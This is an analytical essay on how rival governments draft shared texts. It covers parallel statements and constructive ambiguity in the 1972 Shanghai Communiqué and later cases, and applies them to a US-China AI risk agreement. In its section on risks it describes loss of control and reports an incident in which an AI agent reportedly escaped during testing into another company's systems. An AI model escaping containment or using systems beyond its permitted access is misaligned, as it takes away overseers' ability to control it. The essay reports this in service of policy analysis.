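# Parallel statements and constructive ambiguity in agreements between ideological rivals, and their use for AI risk

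## Why rivals need texts they can both sign

Governments use parallel statements and constructive ambiguity, two techniques of diplomatic drafting, to reach agreements with states whose political systems they reject. Suppose the United States and China each want the other to warn them when an AI system does something dangerous, such as breaking into foreign computer networks during a test. Both would gain from such warnings, and they do not have to like each other to send them. But they still have to agree on a text. If the Chinese draft opens by praising a "shared future for mankind" and the American draft opens by praising democracy, neither delegation can sign the other's draft, and the dispute over the opening can prevent agreement on the warning system.

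In September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the idea to Chinese officials a few days earlier and, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), had kept chip export controls out of it. Yet the summit that followed ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out. Governments can evidently reach an understanding without a formal agreement, and the value of that understanding depends partly on the kind of text that records it.

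### Kinds of text and their legal force

The strongest kind is the treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for other treaties, defines one as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". Even a pair of letters can therefore be a treaty. The parties to a treaty must carry it out in good faith and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

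A political commitment is also an agreement, but the governments do not intend it to be legally binding. In May 2026 a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, provisionally adopted a definition of such a text as a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law (Fife, 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*). The US regulation on the subject, eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), attributes "political or moral weight" to these documents and gives as its example the Helsinki Final Act, the declaration on security and human rights that the Cold War blocs signed in 1975. A government that ignores a political commitment breaks no law, but it may damage its reputation. Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* notes that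 these texts sometimes serve as first drafts of binding ones.

Since a 2022 amendment, US law has required the State Department to send even non-binding instruments to Congress if they could significantly affect foreign policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The department has already sent a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI. The law exempts instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so an AI incident channel under the Pentagon might be exempt from reporting, while the same channel under the Treasury would not.

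Joint communiqués, which governments issue together in wording both have approved, usually after a meeting, are harder to classify because they may or may not be binding. The leading case comes from a dispute between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean seabed. In May 1975 their prime ministers met in Brussels and gave the press an unsigned text recording their decision that the two countries should resolve their problems by negotiation and, as regards the continental shelf, at the International Court in The Hague. Greece took the dispute to the Court alone the next year, arguing that the word "decided" created an obligation. Turkey answered that a communiqué was not an agreement.

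The International Court of Justice (1978) accepted neither position in full. It knew of no rule that would stop a communiqué from being a binding agreement to go to court, so it looked at the actual terms and the circumstances in which the two sides drew them up. In earlier diplomatic notes, Turkey had consistently offered to submit the dispute jointly, after negotiations and under a special agreement. The communiqué also brought forward a meeting of experts, which was hard to reconcile with an unconditional promise to let Greece sue. The Court found by 12 votes to 2 that it had no jurisdiction.

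Forteau's (2025) *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* traces a shift among later courts towards asking what the parties intended and, where the text is silent, looking for that intention in all the evidence. Under this approach, single words have little effect on whether a document is binding. In the South China Sea case between the Philippines and China, the arbitrators judged documents political and aspirational because of the surrounding language, even though the two governments had used the word "agree" in them.

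Negotiators can reduce the uncertainty by writing down whether they mean to be bound. Under the draft that Fife presented, an express statement that a text is not binding is "normally sufficient", though other clauses may contradict it. An older State Department page, *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, advises using "should", "intend to" and "Participants" instead of "shall", "agree" and "Parties", and leaving no doubt about whether a document is binding. Governments have not always wanted that clarity. The article *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* describes a "calculated ambiguity" in the Cairo, Yalta and Potsdam agreements of the Second World War, and records that the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania objected at Helsinki to an explicit statement that the Final Act was not a treaty.

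The weakest text is the unilateral readout, one government's published account of a meeting or understanding, which the other government need not have approved. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on President Trump's visit to Beijing that May describes what both presidents had agreed, but only American officials wrote it. Under the eCFR rule, a unilateral commitment is not an international agreement, although it can occasionally bind the state that makes it, and officials should check whether it is part of a larger set of undertakings. Two readouts may describe the same understanding in different words. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House wrote of "SI incidents" for the September channel, while China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

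### Preambles and operative clauses

Treaties and many political commitments have a preamble and operative clauses. The preamble gives the agreement's reasons and purposes, for example "Recognizing that AI incidents can cross borders", and normally creates no duties of its own. The operative clauses set out what the parties must or may do, for example "each side shall notify the other within 24 hours".

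A preamble can affect how a treaty's duties are interpreted. The United Nations convention on treaties requires interpreters to read a treaty's terms in context, which includes the preamble, and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. A preamble that affirmed each state's sovereignty over its AI industry could thus support a narrow reading of a later clause requiring states to share information about an accident. Forteau notes that the rules of treaty interpretation apply only to treaties, but diplomats can make the same kind of argument about a political commitment. This is one reason rivals fight over opening paragraphs that impose no obligations.

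The Vienna Convention's preamble shows how a text can accommodate opposed systems. It endorses treaties as a means of cooperation among nations "whatever their constitutional and social systems". It also lists non-interference in domestic affairs alongside respect for human rights, so governments that stress either principle can find it in the text.

### Four drafting devices

Rivals have four main ways of keeping their disagreement from blocking a text. The example that goes with each is an invention.

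*Parallel statements* are separate paragraphs in one negotiated text, each setting out one side's position. Unlike in a pair of readouts, each side has accepted the other's paragraphs for publication, though it has not adopted them. The best-known case is the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué between the United States and China. Parallel statements on AI might read, "Side A stated that open debate makes AI safer. Side B stated that public authority makes AI safer."

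*Constructive ambiguity* is wording that negotiators deliberately leave open to different readings so that they can agree on the rest. Each delegation knows, or at least suspects, that the other reads the phrase differently, which distinguishes it from careless vagueness. For example, two governments might agree that "both sides will keep advanced AI under appropriate human control", where one has a company's engineers in mind and the other a state regulator.

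An *interest-based preamble* justifies an agreement by a danger or benefit the parties share. It doesn't appeal to shared political principles, so each government can accept the reasons without accepting anything about how the other rules. For example, it could include the clause "Recognizing that an AI system outside anyone's control would endanger the people of both countries".

The last device is to *leave out values language*, meaning terms that express a contested political ideal, such as democracy, human rights, sovereignty or a shared future for mankind. Drafters replace it with system-neutral wording, which is meant to apply under all legal and political systems without ranking them. For example, "each side will act through its competent authorities" replaces an earlier draft's "through democratically accountable institutions".

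Drafters often add a without-prejudice clause, which provides that nothing in the agreement changes or concedes the parties' positions on a named dispute. The clause doesn't have to describe those positions.

### How Washington and Beijing govern AI

For AI, the devices have to keep two governance models separate. A governance model is how a state organizes political authority and, here, its control of AI, along with the principles it gives for doing so.

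The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an American model that starts from private developers and voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, so that security agencies can run classified tests of the models' hacking ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main testing body for such models, works through voluntary arrangements with the leading laboratories and has no power to license a model or block it. The paper also records that some people see the beginnings of a licensing system in the order. Washington has already gone beyond voluntary measures by using export-control law to bar foreign nationals from an Anthropic model. The American model's stated principles are innovation and national security.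 *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a Chinese view of the same documents, likewise finds that they place AI safety inside a national security framework with close public-private cooperation.

The Chinese model is based on state permission. Providers of generative AI services must file and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, under a system that requires security assessments from developers of large language models. The regulator's head is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, which, as the Asia Society analysis observes, ties AI regulation directly to the control of information. A technical framework that Chinese standards bodies revised in September 2025 covers cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear misuse as well as loss of control. In a July 2026 speech that Xiao quotes,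 President Xi Jinping called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and "always under human control". Abroad, Beijing prefers to work through the UN and through bodies it created, including a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

A text can end up endorsing either model without mentioning ideology. A clause saying that developers "shall register advanced models with the state" would look to American readers like Chinese policy. A clause that left testing to "voluntary cooperation with industry" would present the American arrangement as the norm. Both systems are also unfinished. The Asia Society analysis finds an "expertise-authority gap" in each, because the people who can test frontier models mostly lack the power to make decisions about them, and the officials who have that power mostly cannot test them.

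### The risks on the table

Three dangers recur in proposals for joint work. The first is loss of control, in which an advanced AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The second is misuse by non-state groups, such as terrorists who use a model to help make a biological weapon or criminals who use one to attack a power grid. The third is that one government mistakes the other's accident for an attack. Xiao describes a scenario in which an AI system malfunctions and intrudes on a foreign network. The victim has little time to find out why and, in a climate of distrust, assumes the intrusion was deliberate and retaliates. Xiao also cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Chinese open-source model helped contain it.

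Analysts disagree about where to begin talks. Xiao thinks misuse by non-state groups is the clearest place to start, beginning with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and suggests that both governments designate emergency contacts. In the Asia Society analysis, talks would also probably start with cyber and biological misuse, and would cover loss of control only in the most optimistic scenario. But the analysis describes cyber as an especially sensitive subject, because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure, and says nuclear and biological risks may be easier to make progress on.

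### The argument in four premises

The case for using the drafting devices on AI risk comes down to this:

1. Both sides have an interest in avoiding an AI catastrophe that does not depend on their governance models.
2. Negotiators can leave contested values out of the text or attribute them to one side.
3. Signing such a text does not endorse the other side's model.
4. Negotiators can keep the ambiguity that this requires out of the duties.

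If all four hold, the two governments can reach an AI risk agreement that has practical effect without either accepting the other's way of governing.

Premise 1 requires only that a disaster would be bad for each government for reasons that would still hold if its ideology changed, as a pandemic would be. The two governments don't have to fear the same things equally or stop competing. Premise 2 is only about the wording of the text they sign, so both can go on thinking that their own system is the safer one.

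Premise 3 depends on what "endorsement" means, and signing a text could endorse the other side's governance model in three senses. The signature might legally accept the model. It might look like acceptance to an audience, such as a legislature, an ally or the other country's public. Or it might give the other side wording to quote years later as a concession. A text could be harmless in the first sense and damaging in the second or third, so the premise has to hold for all three.

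Premise 4 is about usefulness. Two governments can live for decades with different readings of a phrase about principles, but they need to read a duty to warn the same way, because the official on duty has to know which events call for a warning, whom to contact and how fast. If one side takes "serious incident" to mean any escape from a test environment and the other takes it to mean only actual damage, the first will wait for a call that the second doesn't think it owes. As of mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither the US nor China had stated publicly who would staff their new channel or what would happen after an alert.

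## Separate statements of position: the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972

Under premise 2 of the argument, negotiators can attribute contested values to one side instead of leaving them out. American and Chinese negotiators did this extensively in the Shanghai Communiqué, the joint text that closed President Richard Nixon's visit to China in February 1972. The two governments had no diplomatic relations. They had fought each other in Korea and were backing opposite sides in Vietnam, and the United States still recognized Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists on Taiwan as the government of China. But both governments worried about the Soviet Union, and Nixon hoped China would help him get out of Vietnam.

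### The draft that Mao rejected

Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, went to Beijing in October 1971 to prepare for Nixon's visit. On the evening of October 22, he gave Premier Zhou Enlai a draft communiqué. In his report to Nixon, published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XVII*, Kissinger called the draft "highly conventional" and said it mainly glided over differences. The text, in the Office of the Historian's *American and Chinese Drafts of the Joint Communiqué, Beijing, October 22-26, 1971*, fits that description. It had the two leaders note "with regret" that there was turmoil in many parts of the world and express the hope of averting conflicts. Kissinger had deliberately held back his wording on Indochina, Korea and South Asia, but the draft already included separate statements by Zhou and Nixon on Taiwan.

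Zhou reacted mildly at first, saying the next evening that the draft could serve as a basis and that the Chinese would want to add their views in places to show differences. On the morning of the 24th, on Mao Zedong's explicit instructions, he delivered what Kissinger called a "scorching one-hour presentation". He said that the Chinese believed in revolutionary progress, and that a peace that put stability above justice would not last. Unless the communiqué set out the fundamental differences, he argued, its wording would have an "untruthful appearance". He dismissed the American draft as the sort of banality that the Soviets would sign without meaning it or observing it.

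Kissinger answered harshly, by his own account, but accepted the format in the same reply. Each side could state its view, provided that the text also identified common ground and did not put the United States on trial or humiliate its president. Winston Lord, the aide who worked on the American drafts, has called Zhou's idea "unprecedented in diplomatic practice", according to China Daily. That may be slightly generous, because the American draft already contained two separate statements on Taiwan. Zhou's innovation was to use separate statements for most of the document.

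### The October drafts

The first Chinese draft arrived that night, with rows of dots after "The U.S. side stated" for the Americans to fill in. The Chinese wrote that people wanted to make revolution and that this was "the irresistible trend of history". They called the peoples' revolutionary struggles just, condemned racial discrimination and described China as the "reliable rear area" of the Indochinese peoples, while Americans were dying in Indochina. Kissinger told Zhou that no American president could sign such a document. Nixon later wrote in his memoirs, as quoted by the Nixon Foundation, that the Chinese draft "underscored" the differences that the American draft had smoothed over.

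The Chinese draft also blurred the line between one side's opinion and an agreed fact. Its general passage began "The Chinese side pointed out that", which implies that what follows is true. The next American draft changed this to "stated its views as follows". Elsewhere the Chinese draft presented Chinese positions as joint ones. It said that the two sides "agreed" that Taiwan was the crucial question obstructing normal relations, and that the leaders of both countries held that Vietnam was the most urgent question in the Far East. The American counter-draft on the morning of the 25th kept both claims but attributed them to the Chinese side, and the published communiqué kept that attribution for the claim about Taiwan. Much of the drafting was therefore about which side would state a claim, and attributing a claim to one side could keep it in the text even if the other side would never have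 agreed to it.

The Americans meanwhile wanted more common ground. For most of the regional disputes, their counter-draft gave a Chinese view, an American view and then a joint position, for example that neither side should complicate the other's efforts to improve relations with Japan. Kissinger admitted to Nixon that the joint positions were rather vapid. The Chinese cut them that evening, and Zhou gave three reasons:

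- The two sides should state common positions only where they had some.
- Agreements this vague would lead each government to explain them in contradictory ways after the summit.
- Joint positions on other countries would give the impression that Washington and Beijing were running Asia together.

The second of these is a good argument against constructive ambiguity in general, and Kissinger adopted it. He reported to Nixon that joint positions on Indochina, Japan or Korea could only have used language "that each side could interpret as it wished".

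Over the rest of that night, each delegation gave the other another draft. The word for what the people of the world wanted changed from "revolution" to "justice" (an American suggestion), back to "revolution", and then to "progress", which the Chinese accepted at 4:45 in the morning. Zhou complained that his side had accepted the American statements of principle unchanged, including one on individual freedom, while the Americans kept weakening his. Kissinger conceded this in his report. By 8:10 a.m. on 26 October, after seven drafts and eleven hours of meetings, the delegations had a tentative text on everything except Taiwan.

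### The State Department's late objections

Kissinger and the Chinese vice foreign minister, Qiao Guanhua, finished the Taiwan wording on Nixon's last night in Beijing, and the Chinese Politburo approved the text. Secretary of State William Rogers and Marshall Green, his assistant secretary for East Asia, had not seen it, because Nixon and Kissinger had kept the State Department out of the drafting. They read it on the way to Hangzhou or soon after landing, and called it a disaster. Lord tells the story in ADST's *Nixon Goes to China* (2013), from a collection of diplomats' oral histories. He thinks they objected mostly out of pique at being left out, though he also says that leaving them out was "no way to do business".

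At least one of the objections had merit. The American paragraph mentioned US defence commitments to South Korea and Japan but not to other allies. PBS's *Shanghai Communiqué Issued* says that Taiwan was the only treaty partner missing. But the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972), the record of that night's talks, shows that others were missing too, since Kissinger cited the Philippines and Thailand as countries that would feel slighted.

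Kissinger and Qiao reopened the text at 10:20 p.m. on 26 February. Kissinger suggested saying that the United States would maintain its existing commitments, without naming any country. Qiao objected because this would obviously cover the commitment to Chiang Kai-shek. The sentence would have appeared under the words "The U.S. side stated", so nobody could have mistaken it for a Chinese opinion, but he still did not want it in a document that his government was going to publish. They removed the treaty commitments altogether. Instead, the United States would have "close ties with and support for" South Korea. They spent about an hour choosing a verb for what it would do with its "existing close bonds" with Japan. Along the way, Kissinger told Qiao, "You don't have to like this. This is our statement." They considered words including "strengthen", "foster", "promote" and Lord's "cherish",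 and settled on "develop".

Qiao refused all three of Rogers's changes to the Taiwan paragraph and warned that insisting on them would mean no communiqué, but he agreed that each government could print its own general statement first in the versions it published. In Shanghai the next day, Kissinger told the press that the American defence relationship with Taiwan would continue, which Lord thought "quite extraordinary" to say on Chinese soil. Washington had been unable to include this in the joint text, even in the part stating its own position.

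### What the published text contains

The U.S. government's *Shanghai Communiqué of 28 February 1972* (1972) first describes the visit, then has one long paragraph for the U.S. side, which begins "The U.S. side stated", and two paragraphs for the Chinese side.

| Subject | The U.S. side | The Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| General outlook | Supports individual freedom and social progress; no country should claim infallibility | "The people want revolution"; big nations should not bully small ones; all foreign troops should go home |
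| Vietnam | Offers the eight-point plan of Washington and Saigon as a basis for a settlement; foresees eventual US withdrawal if talks fail | Firmly supports the seven-point plan of the South Vietnamese communists |
| Korea | Will maintain close ties with South Korea and support its efforts to relax tension | Firmly supports North Korea's eight-point unification programme and the abolition of a UN commission on Korea |
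| Japan | Places the highest value on friendly relations and will develop existing bonds | Opposes a revival of Japanese militarism; supports the Japanese people's desire for neutrality |
| South Asia | Favours the India-Pakistan ceasefire and a withdrawal of forces | Demands an immediate withdrawal; supports Pakistan and self-determination in Kashmir |

Kissinger had worked hard in October to get rid of the word "revolution", but it was back in the communiqué the Americans published four months later. They apparently came to think that attributing the word to the Chinese side was protection enough, at least once the line describing revolutionary struggles as just had been removed. On South Asia the two positions overlapped a good deal, since both governments wanted Indian and Pakistani troops back on their own sides of the ceasefire line. The two governments still stated their positions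 separately, as Zhou had recommended for regional questions.

In the joint part, the two countries first acknowledge "essential differences" between their social systems and foreign policies. They then say that countries should nevertheless settle disputes without force and base their relations on five principles: respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, non-aggression, non-interference in each other's internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. Four shorter statements follow: better relations between the two countries are in everyone's interest; both wish to reduce the danger of military conflict; neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region or accept anyone else's attempt to establish it; and neither will negotiate on behalf of third parties. PBS notes that the hegemony clause was a barely veiled reference to the Soviet Union.

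The communiqué then gives a separate pair of statements on Taiwan, with the Chinese one first in both versions. The practical undertakings come last and are modest. The two sides will facilitate trade and exchanges in fields such as science, culture, sport and journalism, and will stay in contact through various channels, including occasional visits to Beijing by a senior American. The commitment to visits was firmer in the October draft, in which the US government "will send" a representative. Kissinger had this changed in Hangzhou because it sounded like an obligation.

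Excluding the account of the visit, the communiqué's paragraphs attributed to one side or the other take up about twice as much space as the joint ones. This is hard to reconcile with the Nixon Foundation's description of the communiqué as emphasizing the areas of agreement.

### How attribution works

"The Chinese side stated that the people want revolution" is true whether or not anyone wants revolution. By agreeing to publish the sentence, the American government accepted that Beijing held this view without endorsing it. The choice of verb therefore mattered to the negotiators. A second *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972) records that Kissinger was still passing on a colleague's objection to "stated", in the American sentence on Indochina, on the day they finished the text. The published version uses "stressed", which is stronger but does not imply that the other side agrees.

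A joint sentence commits both sides to its content, and can also make each side vouch for the other. Qiao and Kissinger faced this problem with a draft sentence saying that neither country "will" seek hegemony. Qiao asked for "should" instead, saying that nobody ought to think either government could guarantee the other's past or future conduct. Kissinger said that the Chinese wanted to keep open the option of accusing the Americans of hegemony. "Exactly", replied Zhang Wenjin, a senior Chinese diplomat, who offered the Americans the same option. The two sides could have avoided vouching for each other by making their own promises in separate paragraphs, but they wanted a joint sentence and so had to settle for a weaker verb.

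Zhou's complaint about an untruthful appearance suggests another effect of the format, which is that recording disagreements makes the stated agreements more credible. If two hostile governments publish only harmonious statements, a reader can't tell which ones they mean, since they would have written much the same text if they meant none. The disagreements recorded on Vietnam, Korea and Japan show that the drafters were willing to withhold agreement where they didn't have it. This gives the reader some reason to believe them when they say they agree about hegemony. It only works if the disagreements are real and difficult to admit, as they were in 1972. A few token differences recorded for show would add little credibility.

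Kissinger argued to Nixon that a bland text would set allies looking for "hidden meanings or understandings", whereas the American paragraph would show them that Washington stood by them. Lord recalled that Zhou also thought setting out the differences would protect each side. South Korea and North Vietnam could each see from the communiqué that their patron still backed them. The reasoning seems sound to me as far as it goes, but Kissinger was promoting a draft, and the night in Hangzhou exposed a weakness in his argument. Allies also notice what is missing, and by naming two commitments the Americans had invited questions about the rest. Kissinger himself predicted that every other ally in the Pacific would ask "what about us?"

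Each side also had a say over the tone of the other's paragraphs, because neither could publish without the other's consent. Zhou gave up the lines on racial discrimination and on China as a rear area, and Kissinger judged what remained "very mild in comparison to standard Maoist expressions". The milder tone helped Nixon at home but was a risk for Zhou, who had dissidents in his own camp, after years of fiercer public demands. If a government uses parallel statements to show its supporters that it has conceded nothing, they may still notice that its paragraph is milder than its usual rhetoric.

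### Readouts, reservations and interpretive declarations

Kissinger's press briefing in Shanghai worked like a unilateral readout. Although he offered to go over it with Qiao beforehand as a courtesy, he did not need Qiao's agreement to the wording, so he could affirm the defence relationship with Taiwan. But a readout does not prove that the other side has accepted its contents, even just for publication.

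The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a reservation as a unilateral statement by which a state, when it signs or joins a treaty, tries to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. If a treaty among many states required them to report AI incidents within 24 hours, a government might join with a reservation exempting its military systems. If the reservation was permissible and the other states accepted it, the government would not have to report incidents involving those systems to them. A parallel statement, by contrast, doesn't reduce anyone's duties. Reservations also make little sense in a treaty between two states, because a government that wants to change a provision is in effect asking to renegotiate it.

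In an interpretive declaration, a state announces how it understands a provision without claiming to change its effect. Under the same imaginary treaty, a government might declare that it takes "incident" to mean an event that has caused actual damage. Most of the 1972 paragraphs, such as China's opinion of Japanese militarism, did not interpret anything in the joint part. In a treaty, however, a lawyer could use parallel statements, like a preamble, as context for reading a disputed duty. Drafters who want to prevent this would have to rule it out explicitly.

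### Beijing's principles in the joint part

The five principles in the joint part came from Beijing. China and India had written them into an agreement in 1954, and Chinese diplomats had promoted them since as the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence. During Nixon's visit the Chinese foreign minister, Ji Pengfei, told Rogers that easing international tension required respect for them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*. The communiqué lists all five without using the name, but the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nixon's China's Visit and "Sino-U.S. Joint Communiqué"* states that both sides agreed to conduct their relations on the Five Principles of Peaceful Co-Existence. By contrast, the American principle of "individual freedom" appears only in the American paragraph, so Washington can't cite it as something that Beijing accepted.

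The Office of the Historian's copy of the first American draft, which Kissinger handed over before Zhou had asked for separate statements, contains all five principles and the hegemony clause. Kissinger later reminded Qiao in Hangzhou that the Americans had introduced that clause. Zhou therefore did not use the separate paragraphs as a distraction while he slipped Chinese doctrine into the joint ones. The Americans probably thought they were conceding little by including the principles. Most of the list resembles the United Nations Charter, which already commits its members to sovereign equality and forbids the use of force against another state's territorial integrity.

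Still, each side could disclaim only the language in the other's separate paragraphs. An American official could always answer a quotation about revolution by pointing to the words "The Chinese side stated". But non-interference was in the joint text, so Beijing could quote it as an American commitment and call it by its Chinese name. The same would hold for a text on AI. The phrase "shared future for mankind" would do Washington little harm in a paragraph labelled as China's, and considerably more in a joint preamble. Whether including it there would amount to endorsement is a separate question.

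### What followed, up to 1979

After the communiqué, each side kept acting on the positions it had stated. In March 1972 the Chinese government told Washington that it would not get its prisoners of war back without accepting a communist seven-point peace proposal, and China's UN ambassador protested about American intrusions into Chinese waters and airspace, according to summaries from the Office of the Historian. The talks continued. Kissinger (1972), in *My Trip to Peking, June 19-21*, reported seventeen hours of formal meetings in three working days, while the United States was blockading and bombing North Vietnam, China's ally. Neither government had promised to stop supporting its side in the war, so neither could accuse the other of breaking the communiqué by doing so. The text therefore gave them no extra reason to stop talking, though their common interest against Moscow may well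 have kept them talking under any text.

China and the United States found it harder to agree on new joint duties. In mid-1973 Beijing rejected a proposed accord requiring each country to consult the other before negotiations that could affect it, according to *Foreign Relations* documents in *China, June 1973–September 1974*. The two countries did not establish full diplomatic relations until 1979. According to Teaching American History's *Joint Statement Following Discussions with Leaders of the People's Republic of China* (1972), Nixon's trip increased cultural contact and helped prepare the restoration of ties, but did not get the United States the terms it wanted in Vietnam.

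The communiqué alone did not bring about full relations in 1979. PBS notes that Nixon and Kissinger went much further in private than in the text, assuring Zhou that they intended to open full relations as soon as possible, but the Watergate scandal then kept Nixon from doing so. Those assurances also weaken the claim that allies could see from the American paragraph exactly where Washington stood, because Taiwan's government could not have learned of them from the communiqué.

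Rogers and Green thought that the text gave too much away. The journalist James Mann, whom PBS quotes, argues more broadly that Nixon's initiative conveyed American acceptance of the outcome of the Chinese civil war, and that Washington stopped challenging the Communist Party's authority to rule. Arranging the communiqué differently could not have prevented this, because Nixon conveyed much of the message simply by going to Beijing.

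The other criticism, which the participants hardly deny, is that the format postponed the hardest dispute. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the basic theme of the trip and the communiqué was to put off the issue of Taiwan, Lord speaks of kicking it down the road, and Mao said that China could wait a hundred years. On Vietnam and Korea, each government could state its view and let the other's stand. But Beijing wanted something from Washington on Taiwan and cared about the American paragraph as much as its own, so Qiao and Kissinger had to negotiate that paragraph word by word, as if it were a joint statement.

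## Wording that each side can read its own way

On Taiwan, the negotiators could not rely on separate statements alone, so they turned to constructive ambiguity. They looked for American wording that Washington could treat as a report of Chinese opinion and Beijing as a concession. *In Defense of Uncertainty* (Papić, 2021) notes that Kissinger usually gets the credit for the term "constructive ambiguity". In October 1971, however, he had argued against handling Indochina or Japan in the same way.

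### Ambiguity and its neighbours

Both delegations know or suspect that a constructively ambiguous clause has two readings. The readings must be incompatible, so that the delegations would lose the agreement if they chose one. Pehar explains in *Diplomatic Ambiguity* that an ambiguous phrase has several possible meanings, and neither the rest of the text nor the circumstances settle which one applies. "The spy put out the torch" can mean that the spy displayed the torch or extinguished it, and one more sentence about sudden darkness would end the doubt. Unlike a contradictory clause, which asserts two incompatible things, an ambiguous clause asserts only one and leaves the reader unsure which.

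Suppose two states are negotiating inspections of each other's laboratories. These invented clauses show how ambiguity differs from four things people often confuse with it.

| Device | Wording | What the two sides know |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive ambiguity | "Inspections require the consent of the host state." | A thinks the host consents by signing the agreement. B thinks it consents visit by visit. Each knows how the other reads the clause. |
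| Vagueness | "Inspections shall take place at reasonable intervals." | Both read the clause in the same way, but neither can say how long an interval may be. |
| Silence | No clause on inspections | Neither can derive a right or a duty from the text. |
| Gap left for later talks | "The parties shall agree on inspections within a year." | Both know that they have not settled anything yet. |
| Deceit | "Inspections require the consent of the host state." | B sees both readings and keeps quiet. A sees only the first. |

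Papić distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity in much the same way. A vague rule has no pre-established answer to the question it regulates, while an ambiguous rule has several meanings, and a rule can be both. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is vague where it obliges its parties to negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament. The International Court of Justice has held that they must reach a result, but what each party must do, and by when, remains unclear.

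Papić's example of ambiguity is the resolution that the UN Security Council adopted after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015. It called on states to take "all necessary measures" in the territory of the Islamic State. The Council usually uses that phrase to mean military force, but this time it neither authorized force nor decided on it. Governments with different legal theories about bombing Syria could therefore all vote for the text. In *Still agreeing to disagree*, Byers (2021) examines contradictions, redundancies and other deliberate ambiguities in the Council's resolutions on force.

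A gap left for later talks is easier to mistake for ambiguity, since both put off a dispute. In PONARS Eurasia's *The Case for Ambiguous Agreements in U.S.-Russian Relations*, the Russian scholar Mikhail Troitskiy distinguishes an ambiguous deal, which starts a process that each side expects to end well for itself, from a promise of continued engagement, which starts nothing. A government that leaves a gap also has to tell its public that it is still negotiating, while one that signs an ambiguous clause can say that it has already won.

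Deceit and constructive ambiguity use the same words, so one can tell them apart only by finding out what each side knew. Pehar traces the worry about deceit to François de Callières, the eighteenth-century French writer on diplomacy, who warned that a skilled party could exploit an ignorant one and later use the obscure terms as a pretext for war. Fred Iklé, an American theorist of negotiation, thought Stalin had done something similar with the Yalta Declaration of 1945, using its ambiguities to justify the Soviet takeover of Poland. But the American diplomat Averell Harriman recalled that Roosevelt knew about the ambiguities and did not mind them, as long as he could offer an interpretation that suited the United States. On Harriman's account, Roosevelt was not deceived, because he knowingly accepted a text that Stalin, whose army was in Poland, could read differently.

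In an article for YaleGlobal, Troitskiy advises using ambiguity only together with one's counterparts. Such consent means that neither side is deceived, but it does not make the two readings equal. Pehar's longest example concerns the talks on Kosovo at Rambouillet, near Paris, in February 1999. The Kosovo Albanians wanted a referendum on independence, and the Serbian delegation wanted any change after the first three years to require everyone's consent. The mediators wrote that after three years an international meeting would determine a mechanism for a final settlement on several bases, including "the will of the people". Neither delegation liked this. The Albanians asked for the "explicit" will of the people, and the mediators refused. American diplomats then assured the Albanians privately that the phrase did mean a referendum.

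The Serbs saw both readings. When their president complained that the draft was unclear, the European Union's mediator, Wolfgang Petritsch, replied that the drafters had deliberately left important passages open to interpretation. He suggested that the president put his own reading in a side letter, but the president never sent one. Another chapter made a foreign official the final authority on what the draft's civilian provisions meant, and the Serbs expected that official to side with the Albanians. They rejected the text, and NATO began bombing on 24 March. Pehar believes that Washington wanted this refusal, though that reading of the talks is contested, and he does not claim that the clause alone caused the breakdown. The Serbian calculation made sense whatever Washington intended, because an ambiguous clause is worth little to a party that expects its opponent to choose the interpreter.

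### A verb: what the United States "acknowledges"

In the 1972 communiqué, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan*, the US government "acknowledges that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain" that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and "does not challenge that position". Read narrowly, this describes Chinese opinion, and in 1972 it was accurate about both governments, since Chiang Kai-shek's also claimed to represent all of China. An American could agree with every word without having a view on whether the opinion was right. Read generously, it shows the US government nearly accepting the position, by acknowledging it and declining to challenge it. The Chinese text used *renshi dao* (认识到), roughly "to be aware of" or "to realize", which is about as noncommittal as the English verb.

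The governments reused the sentence, with changes, in the communiqué that established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979. In the American Institute in Taiwan's *Joint Communique of the United States of America and the People's Republic* (1979), the United States still "acknowledges", but it now acknowledges "the Chinese position" that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it. The governments also dropped the reference to Chinese people on both sides of the strait and moved the sentence from the American paragraph to a list of points that they emphasize together.

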